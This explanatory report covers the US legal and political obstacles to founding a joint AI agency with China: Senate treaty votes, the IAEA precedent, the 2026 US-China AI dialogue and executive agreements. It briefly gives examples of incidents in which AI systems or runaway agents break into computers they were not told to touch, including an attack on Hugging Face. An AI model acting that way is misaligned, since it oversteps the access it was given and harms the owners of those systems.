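# US domestic political and legal obstacles to co-founding an AI agency with China

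## What founding an AI agency with China would ask of the United States

An international AI agency would be a body through which governments jointly manage the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. OpenAI's leaders proposed one in 2023, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Many other proposals have followed, and a good number assume that the United States and China would found the body together, because most developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) work in one country or the other. "Joint agency" below means an AI body that both countries would belong to from its founding.

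The United States and China have no joint AI agency. Creating one would depend partly on China, but much of the difficulty would remain even if China were willing. The US Constitution divides the power to make agreements between the president and Congress, so a president can promise only what the president can deliver alone or with Congress.

### What a joint agency might do

An AI agency founded with China could be anything from something like a phone line to something like an inspectorate, and the demands on Washington grow very quickly as it becomes more like an inspectorate.

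At the modest end, each government would report its own companies' AI incidents to the other, such as a system breaking into computers that nobody told it to touch. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, countries made a similar agreement to notify each other, through the IAEA, of nuclear accidents that might spread radiation across borders. The United States would need a contact point, some staff and a shared definition with China of what counts as an incident.

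A more ambitious agency would set standards, such as the tests a developer should run before releasing a powerful model. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for aviation and leaves each country to apply them. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that pre-release duties are the natural next subject for the US and Chinese governments, since incident alerts help only after something has gone wrong. But American experts would have to discuss testing methods with Chinese experts, which US law partly restricts, and someone in the United States would have to make companies follow the standards.

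Allowing inspections is probably the biggest step on the scale for the United States, because an international body would gain rights over American companies that never signed the agreement. To check compliance, the agency would need to send people into data centres, the large buildings full of specialised chips where companies train and run frontier models. Most of these buildings belong to private firms, and some of the inspectors might be Chinese nationals.

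Enforcement comes last. The agency might, for example, cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model and penalize violators. Even the IAEA has little power to enforce its rules. Its board reports violators to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto. An agency that could punish either of its founders would have very little precedent.

### The acts Washington would have to perform

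For anything beyond the phone line, the United States would have to do roughly seven things, in this order.

1. Negotiate. The president decides whether to talk, about what and through which officials. Congress can't take over the talks, though it can get in the way with a spending restriction, a clause in a budget law that forbids using federal money for a stated purpose.
2. Sign. The president signs, or authorises an official to do so, and for a binding agreement that official must first consult the secretary of state. Signing a treaty usually signals an intention to join and does not yet bind the country.
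3. Obtain consent. Depending on the form of the agreement, the president needs two-thirds of the senators present, or an ordinary law from both houses, or nobody. For a treaty, ratification comes afterwards: it is the president's own final act binding the country.
4. Pay. Only Congress can appropriate money. A department might run a hotline out of its existing budget, but not an inspectorate.
5. Grant legal status. An international body needs to hire people, rent offices and keep its files safe from lawsuits and searches. The president grants these protections by order, under a statute that Congress wrote and can change.
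6. Pass domestic law. Congress controls this step entirely. Without implementing legislation, meaning a US law that gives an international obligation effect inside the country, an inspector would probably have no right to enter a data centre whose owner objected.
7. Stay in. In practice presidents have decided on withdrawal, a country's formal exit from an agreement or organisation, which usually follows a notice period. Congress can push in the same direction by cutting off the money.

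The president controls the start and end of the process, and Congress controls most of the steps in between. A president acting alone could open a channel for incident reports almost immediately, but would need Congress to create a right of inspection.

### Four forms of agreement

The third act, consent, depends on which of four forms the agreement takes.

A Senate-approved treaty is an agreement that the president ratifies after two-thirds of the senators present consent, as Article II of the Constitution requires. The president may still decline to ratify after the Senate consents.

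A congressional-executive agreement is a binding international agreement that Congress authorises or approves by passing an ordinary law. Formally, this takes a simple majority in each house, but the filibuster means that most ordinary laws in effect need 60 votes in the Senate.

A sole executive agreement also binds the country under international law, but the president makes it on presidential authority alone, without a vote in Congress. Lawyers disagree about how much it can cover.

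A nonbinding arrangement is a political commitment between governments that creates no duty under international law. Either side can drop it without breaking the law, though doing so may be embarrassing.

### What the two governments have agreed so far

Everything Washington and Beijing have announced about AI looks like the nonbinding kind.

The contacts began under President Joe Biden, who agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round. When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they did affirm one substantive point, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

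Donald Trump returned to the subject on a state visit to Beijing in May 2026. Before the visit, Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) discussed whether the leaders could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation. The visit produced an agreement on procedure. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments.

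It is safest to assume that nobody signed an AI "safety pact", although some reports described one. Their sourcing is weak, and better sources point the other way. Guo spoke only of a dialogue. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, counted few major new deals of any kind from the summit. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the coming meeting as the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration, which would be odd two months after a pact.

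The first talks took place in New York in September, days before Xi's state visit to Washington, as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism (China Media Group, *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心*, 2026). Officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). After meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency hotline (Hong Kong Economic Journal, *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*). Bessent hoped to work towards protocols on the main risks, including runaway AI agents and non-state actors.

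The presidents endorsed this at their summit on 23–25 September. Each government then published its own version, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduced both in English.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree[d] on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
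| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The texts are close, but they differ noticeably in what they call the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", so his administration now uses "SI" for the technology as a whole. (Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human, which is not what the White House means.) *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to use the new term. Beijing's own documents don't support that claim. The official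 Chinese list, published by state television as *中美达成八点成果共识* (CCTV News, 2026), uses the ordinary Chinese word for AI, and Xinhua's English-language *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also uses the ordinary term. The difference hardly matters for a hotline, but a binding agreement would need one definition of what it regulates, and the two governments have not agreed on what to call it.

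AI is only the seventh of eight points on the Chinese list, after drug enforcement and before a pair of pandas for the Atlanta zoo. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November that the presidents' coming meeting in Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue, ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. He said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. On the scale of possible agency functions, that is a small first move from incident reports towards standards, since exchanging good practice obliges neither side to adopt it. According to the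 same article, Trump was reluctant at the September summit to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, which would extend the 2024 statement well beyond nuclear weapons. It is unclear how far, because the Reuters report that ran as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring to both "any military decisions" and a "major military operation", which are very different promises. The Chinese account is even vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, with no reference to armed forces. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military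 AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

There is no good evidence that the exchange due in November took place. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, in the version that Xiong edited, nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions a session of the dialogue. On 24 November, Caixin still described the session as planned for that month. Officials may have met quietly alongside the summit, much as they first discussed AI alongside trade talks. But both governments had announced the exchange in advance and neither then publicized it, so it was low-key at best. Trump and Xi should have another chance to take it up in mid-December, when they expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

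### Who speaks for the United States

In Geneva in 2024, officials from the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. In 2026 Bessent speaks for the United States, apparently because AI got onto the agenda through trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) presents the September exchange as part of consultations on economic and trade issues, on which Bessent already had a working relationship with He Lifeng. Bessent has the advantages of access to the president and regular meetings with the Chinese. But his role also ties AI safety to tariffs, so a dispute over imports could delay talks about runaway software.

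The Treasury does not test AI models, though. The federal government's main civilian testers work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The center is part of a standards laboratory that cannot regulate companies or conclude agreements with foreign governments. Another part of Commerce writes the export controls on advanced chips, which Beijing resents. The State Department has embassies and treaty lawyers but relies on others for technical judgment. The Energy Department's laboratories have the nuclear weapons expertise, and the Pentagon handles military AI.

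Congress created these departments to handle older subjects and has not created a federal AI regulator that could bring the technical work together. No law designates a department to lead on AI abroad, so the president can give the job to whichever official he trusts. Lawmakers do not take part in the talks, although some wrote letters before the September summit.

It isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to trigger the incident channel, as Berkowitz noted in September. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. If Beijing sent a warning to the Treasury, somebody there would have to find colleagues elsewhere who could judge it. A warning to Beijing would usually have to start with a private company.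 In the interview that the Hong Kong Economic Journal reported, Bessent gave the example of runaway AI agents hacking Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI tools. He held OpenAI's management responsible, and said that the labs must answer for their own conduct and can slow down whenever they like. That may be fair, but it leaves companies holding the facts that a joint agency would need.

The departments also disagree. Bessent had spoken of differences between the Treasury and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. When asked about them after Shenzhen, he played them down and said that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions", AsiaOne reported. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude that an American position on AI is firm only once the president has personally taken it, and only for as long as he keeps it.

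## The two-thirds vote in the Senate

A Senate-approved treaty is the most formal promise an American president can make to another country. It would partly address the Chinese worry that an American position on AI lasts only as long as one president holds it, because two-thirds of senators would also have backed it. But no party has held two-thirds of the seats since the 1960s, so in practice a treaty founding a joint agency would need votes from both parties.

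### From signature to ratification

American diplomats negotiate and sign the text, and the president then decides whether to send it to the Senate. The U.S. Senate's *Arthur J. Rynearson on the Senate in the Treaty-Making Process* explains that only agreements the president designates as treaties have to go there. Senators can still object informally. Rynearson, a lawyer who used to draft treaty conditions for senators, remembers a committee chairman who threatened to stall diplomatic appointments until the president submitted a particular agreement.

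The Senate refers each treaty to its Foreign Relations Committee, which can report it back favourably, unfavourably or without a recommendation, or do nothing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), if the committee does nothing, the treaty stays there. Unlike bills, treaties carry over when a two-year Congress ends. If the committee has reported a treaty but the full Senate hasn't finished with it by then, the treaty goes back to the committee, which has to report it again.

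On the floor, senators could amend the treaty's text, but the other country would then have to agree to the change. They normally change the resolution of ratification instead, which is the document in which the Senate gives its consent. They can attach reservations, which limit what the United States accepts, or understandings and declarations, which set out how it reads the treaty or means to apply it. Each of these needs only a simple majority. So 51 senators could add a condition that Beijing would never accept, and the treaty would not take effect even if the Senate then approved it. Senators can also filibuster, but a treaty with 67 supporters already has the 60 votes needed to end debate, so a filibuster would mainly use up floor time.

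The Senate's final vote on a treaty requires a two-thirds majority. Senate Rule XXX, as published by the Government Publishing Office, requires "the concurrence of two-thirds of the Senators present", which follows the Constitution. The Congressional Research Service describes this as two-thirds of those present and voting, so a treaty needs at least two yes votes for every no. If all 100 senators vote, 67 must vote yes, and 34 can block the treaty. If only 96 vote, 64 yes votes are enough, and 33 senators can block it.

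If the president then chooses to ratify the treaty, the secretary of state prepares an instrument of ratification that includes the Senate's conditions. Rynearson explains that for a treaty between two countries, the governments exchange these instruments once each finds the other's version consistent with its own.

### Stalling without a vote

Opponents of a treaty often don't need 34 votes to block it, because the Senate doesn't have to vote on it. The classic example is the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which has never received a vote in the full Senate. The convention is also relevant to AI because it created an international authority that licenses private companies to mine the deep seabed.

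Ronald Reagan refused to sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982, mostly because of its seabed mining rules. Governments revised those rules in 1994, and Bill Clinton submitted the convention and the revisions to the Senate that October. Jesse Helms, who became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee a few months later, opposed it and took no action. Under a friendlier chairman, the committee approved it 19–0 in 2004, but the majority leader never brought it to a vote, and it returned to the committee when that Congress ended. The committee approved it again in 2007, by 17–4, but the full Senate again did not vote. John Kerry held more hearings in 2012. By that July, 34 senators had publicly opposed the convention, enough to block a two-thirds majority, and Kerry gave up on a vote. The full Senate has never voted on it, although the Navy, the US Chamber of Commerce and presidents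 of both parties all supported it.

Even one senator can delay a treaty for years. The Senate usually approves uncontroversial treaties by unanimous consent, since a full debate takes days of floor time. Rand Paul of Kentucky withheld his consent from a group of routine tax treaties for most of the 2010s. The Senate approved several of them by large majorities in 2019, after its leaders set aside time for debate.

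Senators can also discourage a president before he signs anything. In July 1997 they voted 95–0 for a resolution setting conditions for joining any new climate agreement, as the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records. One condition was that developing countries, which then included China, take on commitments over the same period. The Kyoto Protocol gave them no such commitments, and Clinton's administration signed it anyway but never submitted it to the Senate. A joint agency that put equal duties on China would at least avoid that objection.

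### What separated the successes from the failures

The table gives six well-known votes. A Democratic president supported each treaty, so the last column shows how many Republicans crossed party lines to vote for it.

| Treaty | Vote | Yes votes needed | Margin | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Versailles, March 1920 | 49–35 | 56 | 7 short | 28 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, April 1997 | 74–26 | 67 | 7 to spare | 29 |
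| Comprehensive nuclear test ban, October 1999 | 48–51 | 66 | 18 short | 4 |
| New START (nuclear arms, with Russia), December 2010 | 71–26 | 65 | 6 to spare | 13 |
| Disability rights convention, December 2012 | 61–38 | 66 | 5 short | 8 |
| Kigali Amendment (refrigerant gases), September 2022 | 69–27 | 64 | 5 to spare | 21 |

(In 1999 Robert Byrd of West Virginia answered "present" and did not vote. Counting him among the senators present would raise the requirement to 67 and the shortfall to 19.)

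The Treaty of Versailles failed over conditions the Senate attached to it. The treaty would have brought the United States into the League of Nations, which President Woodrow Wilson had largely designed. The version before the Senate in March 1920 carried reservations by the Republican leader, Henry Cabot Lodge, chiefly to keep the League from committing American forces without Congress's approval. Wilson wouldn't accept these terms and told Democrats to reject the treaty. Twenty-three of them did, alongside twelve Republicans who opposed the League in any form, and the treaty fell seven votes short of two-thirds.

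Clinton's votes on the chemical weapons treaty and the test ban are the most useful comparison, since the Senate had 55 Republicans both times. He spent months bargaining over the chemical weapons treaty, accepted 28 conditions, and had the support of the chemical industry and of Bob Dole, his Republican opponent in the previous election. Before the final vote, senators struck out several further conditions, including one that would have made the president refuse inspectors from certain countries. (Congress passed the domestic law that the inspectors needed separately, in 1998.) The test ban had no such preparation. Republican leaders scheduled the vote at short notice, Clinton found that he didn't have enough support, and a few opponents blocked a postponement that many senators in both parties wanted. Bad management only partly explains why the treaty fell 18 votes short. Many Republicans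 also doubted that anyone could detect small tests, or that American warheads would stay reliable without testing.

Barack Obama won Senate approval for New START with the military's support and a promise to spend about $85 billion on the nuclear weapons complex over ten years. Two years later the Senate rejected the disability convention, which would have required almost no changes in the United States because its supporters had modelled it on existing American law. Opponents argued that a UN committee might interfere with parents who taught their children at home, although the committee could only make recommendations. This suggests that senators could object to a joint AI agency on grounds of sovereignty even if it had little power.

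The Kigali Amendment had the support of American manufacturers, which already made the replacement gases, and Congress had passed a law in 2020 to phase out the old ones. Even so, the Senate voted 96–0 to add a condition, proposed by Dan Sullivan of Alaska and Mike Lee of Utah, that the United States seek to end China's treatment as a developing country under the treaty.

On this evidence, a treaty passes when a group that Republicans respect, such as the military or a large industry, asks for it and undecided senators get something in return. How much the treaty demands seems to matter less. But six votes are a small sample, and one that overstates a treaty's chances, because presidents usually avoid votes they expect to lose.

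### How the United States joined the IAEA

The nearest precedent for a joint agency is the IAEA, which the United States founded in 1957 with the Soviet Union as a member. President Dwight Eisenhower had proposed it at the United Nations in December 1953, and governments took almost three years to negotiate its founding treaty, called the statute. According to the National Security Archive (2017), the Americans claimed a "role of leadership", while the Soviets joined despite "complete skepticism" that the agency would be effective.

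Eisenhower sent the statute to the Senate at an awkward time, on 22 March 1957. Senator John Bricker of Ohio had spent years campaigning for a constitutional amendment to limit the power to make international agreements, and a milder version had failed in the Senate by one vote in 1954. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Remembering the Bricker Amendment* attributes the amendment's support more to fear of what treaties might do than to anger at presidents who avoided them. In *Special Message to the Congress Requesting Ratification of the Statute*, Eisenhower (1957) tried to reassure senators who had this fear. He said that inspectors would guard against military use of the nuclear material, and that the United States would supply material only as this system came into effect and had no obligation to disclose secrets.

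Senators resisted anyway. On 2 May Eisenhower met his advisers to discuss the senators' objections, which Admiral Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, went through. *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (Goodpaster, 1957) contains the staff secretary's notes on the meeting.

| Objection in the Senate | The administration's answer |
|---|---|
| The agency is a "give away". | It is not. |
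| It will help more countries to build nuclear weapons. | They will do so anyway, and the treaty at least provides for inspection. |
| "Red China" can join. | The United States can leave on due notice, and China would have to accept inspection. |
| It is unnecessary, because the United States already has agreements with individual countries. | Those agreements cover only some friendly countries, and many countries face no inspection. |
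| Soviet satellite states could get American nuclear material. | The United States can direct its contributions to countries with which it has treaties. |
| Members could later amend the statute against American interests. | An amendment needs two-thirds, binds the United States only if it ratifies, and leaves it free to quit. |

The list does not include Soviet membership itself, though Goodpaster recorded only some of the objections. Eisenhower then telephoned to arrange a meeting with two leading Republican senators, William Knowland and Bourke Hickenlooper, and spent forty minutes with them the next morning.

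The Foreign Relations Committee held four days of hearings in May, joined by senators from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for both houses. Time's *Foreign-Aid Victory* reported that the committee then approved membership with one condition, over the State Department's protests. The condition dealt with the last objection in Goodpaster's notes. The United Nations' *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957) reproduces its final wording, which requires any amendment to the statute to go to the Senate for consent. If the members adopt an amendment that the Senate formally refuses, the United States "will not remain a member".

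On 18 June, less than three months after Eisenhower submitted the statute, the Senate approved it by 67–19. With 86 senators voting, it needed 58 votes, so it passed with nine to spare.

The Soviet Union ratified on 8 April, before the hearings began. The statute required eighteen ratifications, and at least three had to come from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. By 19 July twenty countries had ratified, but the Soviet Union was the only one of those five. Britain, Canada, France and the United States all deposited their ratifications on 29 July, which brought the agency into existence. The Soviet Union had therefore committed itself to an agency that could not start until at least two Western powers joined. China could likewise ratify a joint AI agency's statute early, at little risk, because it would not be bound until the United States had ratified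 too.

Congress set the terms of US participation in a separate, ordinary law of 28 August, about a month after Eisenhower ratified and a month before the agency's first conference. The law requires American representatives to vote as the president instructs (U.S. Code's *Actions and votes of representatives*) and officials to keep committees of both houses informed about the agency. It also controlled how much nuclear material the government could hand over. The law repeated the Senate's condition that if the Senate formally refuses an amendment and notifies the president, most of the domestic legal authority for taking part ends (U.S. Code's *Termination of authority and participation in Agency*, 2019), so a president who wanted to stay in could not lawfully carry on as before.

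The agency's first head was Sterling Cole, a Republican congressman and a leading member of the Joint Committee. According to David Fischer's history of the agency, the Soviets stated for the record that they preferred someone from a neutral country, but they did not insist on a vote.

The Senate has agreed before to found an agency with a rival, during a much more dangerous rivalry than today's. That is encouraging for a joint AI agency, but the earlier case differs in two big ways.

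First, the statute that senators approved in 1957 did not commit the United States to inspections at home. It let the agency inspect only projects that used its material or help, or activities that a government asked it to inspect. The United States expected to be a supplier, so the inspectors would mostly visit reactors in other countries. An AI agency that checked both founders would send inspectors into American data centres.

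The other difference is that in 1957 the administration reassured senators partly by telling them that Beijing would probably stay out. In his message, Eisenhower promised "reasonable assurance" against the entry of nations excluded from the United Nations, where the government in Taiwan then held China's seat. Fischer notes that the People's Republic did not join the IAEA until 1984.

The Senate's condition has been fairly harmless in practice. Senators approved an enlargement of the agency's board by 80–0 in March 1962, according to the roll-call database Voteview (1962), and another amendment by 97–0 in September 1988, according to Voteview. But although no senator voted against the 1988 amendment, it waited at least twenty months for approval, since its document number shows that the president had submitted it during the previous Congress. An AI agency would have to revise its tests and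 thresholds much faster. Its founders could put these in technical rules that the agency can change by itself, but senators who wanted a condition like the 1957 one would probably want it to cover those rules too.

### The Senate from January 2027

Democrats won control of the Senate in November 2026. Mary Peltola beat Dan Sullivan in Alaska, the last undecided race, and the new Senate will have 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans (EconoTimes, *Peltola's Alaska Victory Gives Democrats a 56-44 Senate Majority*, 2026).

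If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes. A united Democratic side would therefore need 11 Republicans, and 34 of the 44 Republicans could block the treaty. Absences lower the threshold slightly. If four Republicans who disliked the treaty stayed away, it would need 64 of 96 votes, and eight Republicans would be enough.

A treaty would need the votes of 11 of the 44 Republicans, or a quarter of them. New START won 31 per cent of Republicans, which would be about 14 votes in the new Senate. The disability convention won 17 per cent, which would be seven or eight votes, too few for approval. A Democratic Senate could therefore plausibly approve a treaty that had the kind of Republican support New START had.

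But Donald Trump will be president until January 2029, and all of those Republicans were deciding whether to help a Democrat. The count can be quite different when a Republican submits the treaty. If all 44 Republicans followed Trump, he would need 23 Democrats. Republican presidents have done very well with arms treaties. The Senate approved Reagan's treaty on medium-range missiles by 93–5 in 1988 and George W. Bush's treaty with Russia by 95–0 in 2003. Time reported a vote of 80–19 for the limited test ban treaty of 1963, submitted by John F. Kennedy, a Democrat. That was a smaller majority, but still 14 votes more than he needed. The usual explanation is that senators who favour arms control support such a treaty whoever submits it, while hawks trust a president from their own side.

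It is not clear that this would work for Trump. Democrats will decide which treaties reach the floor, and some may not want to give him a diplomatic victory, or may demand conditions he would refuse. Republicans have often followed him, but he has never asked them to accept Chinese inspectors. All of those arms treaties were with Moscow, so they don't show how senators would treat a security agreement with Beijing.

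### Why presidents send so few treaties

A president may well decide not to seek the two-thirds vote. In the first fifty years under the Constitution, the federal government made 60 treaties with Senate consent and 27 executive agreements, which are binding but do not need that vote. Between 1939 and 1989 it made 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements, so treaties fell from about 69 per cent of the total to under 6 per cent. These figures come from a draft guide to US foreign relations law on the ALI Adviser, a website of the American Law Institute. According to the draft, presidents have used the Senate route even less in recent years. Obama sent the Senate 38 treaties in eight years. Trump sent only about five in his first term, and Joe Biden did little to reverse the trend.

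Scholars disagree about why presidents turned from treaties to executive agreements. *Treaty Politics and the Rise of Executive Agreements* (2009), by the political scientists Glen Krutz and Jeffrey Peake, argues that they did so mainly for efficiency, because a modern government makes far more agreements than the Senate has time to debate, and that Congress has mostly gone along with the change. Others argue that the parties are now so polarised that presidents cannot win two-thirds of the Senate for anything important and have stopped trying. Peake's later book, *Dysfunctional Diplomacy*, gives polarisation much more weight.

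Both are probably right, but about different periods. Polarisation can't explain the long shift, because executive agreements already outnumbered treaties by more than sixteen to one in the half-century to 1989, when the parties were much closer together. It better explains Obama's later years, after the disability convention failed and 34 senators had come out against the Law of the Sea. It explains Trump's first term less well, because his party held the Senate for all four years and he still sent it almost no treaties, which suggests he didn't much want them.

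If presidents avoid the Senate mostly by choice, one who really wanted a treaty with China to create a joint agency could still try for it, using the kind of bargaining that won the chemical weapons vote. If polarisation is the main obstacle, the same effort could take a year or more and end without ratification, as with the Law of the Sea convention.

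## Agreements made without the two-thirds vote

A president who doesn't expect to get 67 votes in the Senate has three other ways to make an agreement with China, two of which bind the United States. Executive agreements have the same status under international law as Senate-approved treaties, according to the draft guide on the ALI Adviser, so China would have the same legal claim on the United States under an executive agreement as under a treaty. The forms differ mainly in how much of the agreement the president can carry out domestically.

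### Nonbinding arrangements

Presidents have good reason to like nonbinding arrangements, such as those on AI with Beijing, because Congress does not have to vote on them and officials can change the terms as the technology changes. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) quotes a 2025 submission to the UN's International Law Commission in which the United States praised such instruments for their flexibility and "minimal procedural or other requirements". The State Department's published legal justification for all of them is that the president represents the nation in foreign affairs. The department used this justification for a June 2026 memorandum with Iran and for a political understanding among several countries about military AI.

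Until recently, Congress often had no way of knowing what presidents had promised like this. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 made the secretary of state send Congress the text of executive agreements, but only the binding ones. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee called the act "long-outdated" in the Congressional Record (2022), and Congress extended it that December. The new text is in the U.S. Code's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*. For a nonbinding instrument that qualifies, the secretary must now:

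- send the text to the leaders of both houses and to the two foreign affairs committees within about a month, with an explanation of the president's authority to make it
- tell them what new laws or regulations the United States would need to carry it out fully
- publish it on the State Department's website within about four months, unless an exception such as secrecy applies.

An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably have a significant impact on foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either committee writes to the secretary about it. The second condition gives the opposition some power. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used it to ask for the administration's arrangements with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States, and the State Department included the text in its May report.

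The AI dialogue that Trump and Xi announced in September 2026 should qualify for reporting to Congress and publication. Under the State Department's regulation, the relevant factors include an instrument's importance to relations with another country and the interest Congress and the public take in it. If the department agrees, Congress should have received the text in October, and the public should see it by late January. Officials might argue that they have no joint text to report, since each government published its own list.

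The Shenzhen understanding on military AI could more easily avoid the reporting requirement. Congress exempted nonbinding instruments that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The act also requires officials to write down binding oral agreements, but it doesn't clearly require this for nonbinding ones. Compliance is patchy too. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, urged the State Department to report more promptly and completely. The publisher of Lawfare, a site about national security law, has sued over late and missing texts, and on 31 August a federal court let most of the case proceed.

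Perfect reporting would let lawmakers find out what the president had promised while they could still do something about it, but it wouldn't give Congress a veto.

### What a president can promise alone

A sole executive agreement binds the country without any vote, and its scope can be broad. On 22 January 2026 Trump took the United States into the Board of Peace, a new international organisation for peace-building in Gaza and possibly other conflict areas. The State Department (2026) cited only the president's constitutional power over the "conduct of foreign relations" as the legal basis. Just Security's *Some Questions About Trump's Executive Order Granting Privileges and Immunities* (2026) found no Senate consent and no statute that appeared to authorise membership.

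That may still have been lawful. Just Security's *Expert Q&A on the Charter of the Board of Peace* (2026) called the president's position plausible because the charter requires so little of members. They pay only what they choose to, and the Board has no jurisdiction inside their territory without their consent. The United States joined the International Solar Alliance on similar terms in 2021, also without a vote in Congress. One statute says that certain State Department powers do not include joining an international organisation, or taking part in one for more than a year, without Congress's approval. But a president who relies on the Constitution instead can argue that this limit doesn't apply to him.

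A joint agency that only exchanged incident reports, charged no compulsory dues and had no powers on American soil could probably start the same way. A promise to limit what private companies train is much harder, because the president would have to enforce it against companies that never agreed to it, and three Supreme Court decisions suggest he couldn't.

During the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No statute allowed this, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown* (1952). Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion, which judges have relied on ever since, that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress is against it. Truman was in the weakest position, because Congress had considered giving presidents this power in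 1947 and decided not to.

*Dames & Moore* (1981) shows how a president can win in court without clear authority from Congress. To free American hostages in Iran, Jimmy Carter agreed to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, a company that said Iran owed it more than $3 million, challenged this and lost in the Supreme Court. No statute directly authorized suspending the lawsuits, but the justices found that Congress had long accepted presidents' settling such claims, a practice going back to 1799.

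In *Medellín* (2008), the Supreme Court held that even some Senate-approved treaties do not work as domestic law without legislation, and that the president cannot give them that force on his own. The International Court of Justice had ruled under those treaties that the United States must review the cases of José Medellín and 50 other Mexicans, because the authorities hadn't told them of their right to contact their consulate. George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas. The justices treated the claims settlements as a narrow exception that rested on a very long practice.

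Suppose a president agrees with Xi to cap the computing power that anyone in either country may use to train a model, and an American company exceeds the cap. After *Medellín*, the agreement alone would give the government no grounds to fine the company or close its data centre. *Dames & Moore* wouldn't help the government much either, since presidents have no long history of restricting domestic research by agreement with foreign governments. The closest comparison is *Youngstown*, where Truman interfered with private property for national security reasons without a clear statute, and lost even though the country was at war.

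The president's lawyers would therefore look for an existing statute. In a 2023 order, Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers report large training runs. Trump revoked the order in 2025. The act lets the government collect information from industry, so a promise to share reports would have a firmer legal basis than a promise to cap training. The president's emergency economic powers mainly cover property in which foreigners have an interest, so they would be hard to apply to an American company training a model at home.

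Acting alone, the president can limit what the government's own laboratories and armed forces build, put conditions in federal contracts and ask companies to cooperate. An executive agreement might have more force against a state such as California than against a private company such as OpenAI. Justia's *The Domestic Obligation of Executive Agreements* describes a line of cases, from *Belmont* in 1937 to *Garamendi* in 2003, in which executive agreements overrode state law. But those cases concerned financial claims, and judges might not extend them to state laws on AI safety.

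### Approval by ordinary law

A congressional-executive agreement can reach private companies, because Congress can put the domestic rules in the same law that approves the agreement.

Congress can approve an agreement before or after it is negotiated. In 1792 it authorised the postmaster general to make arrangements with foreign postmasters. Later that year he concluded one with Britain covering mail to Canada, which needed no further vote. Most executive agreements still have some basis in statute. The ALI Adviser cites a study of those made between 1946 and 1972, in which 88.3 per cent rested at least partly on a statute and 5.5 per cent on the president's authority alone.

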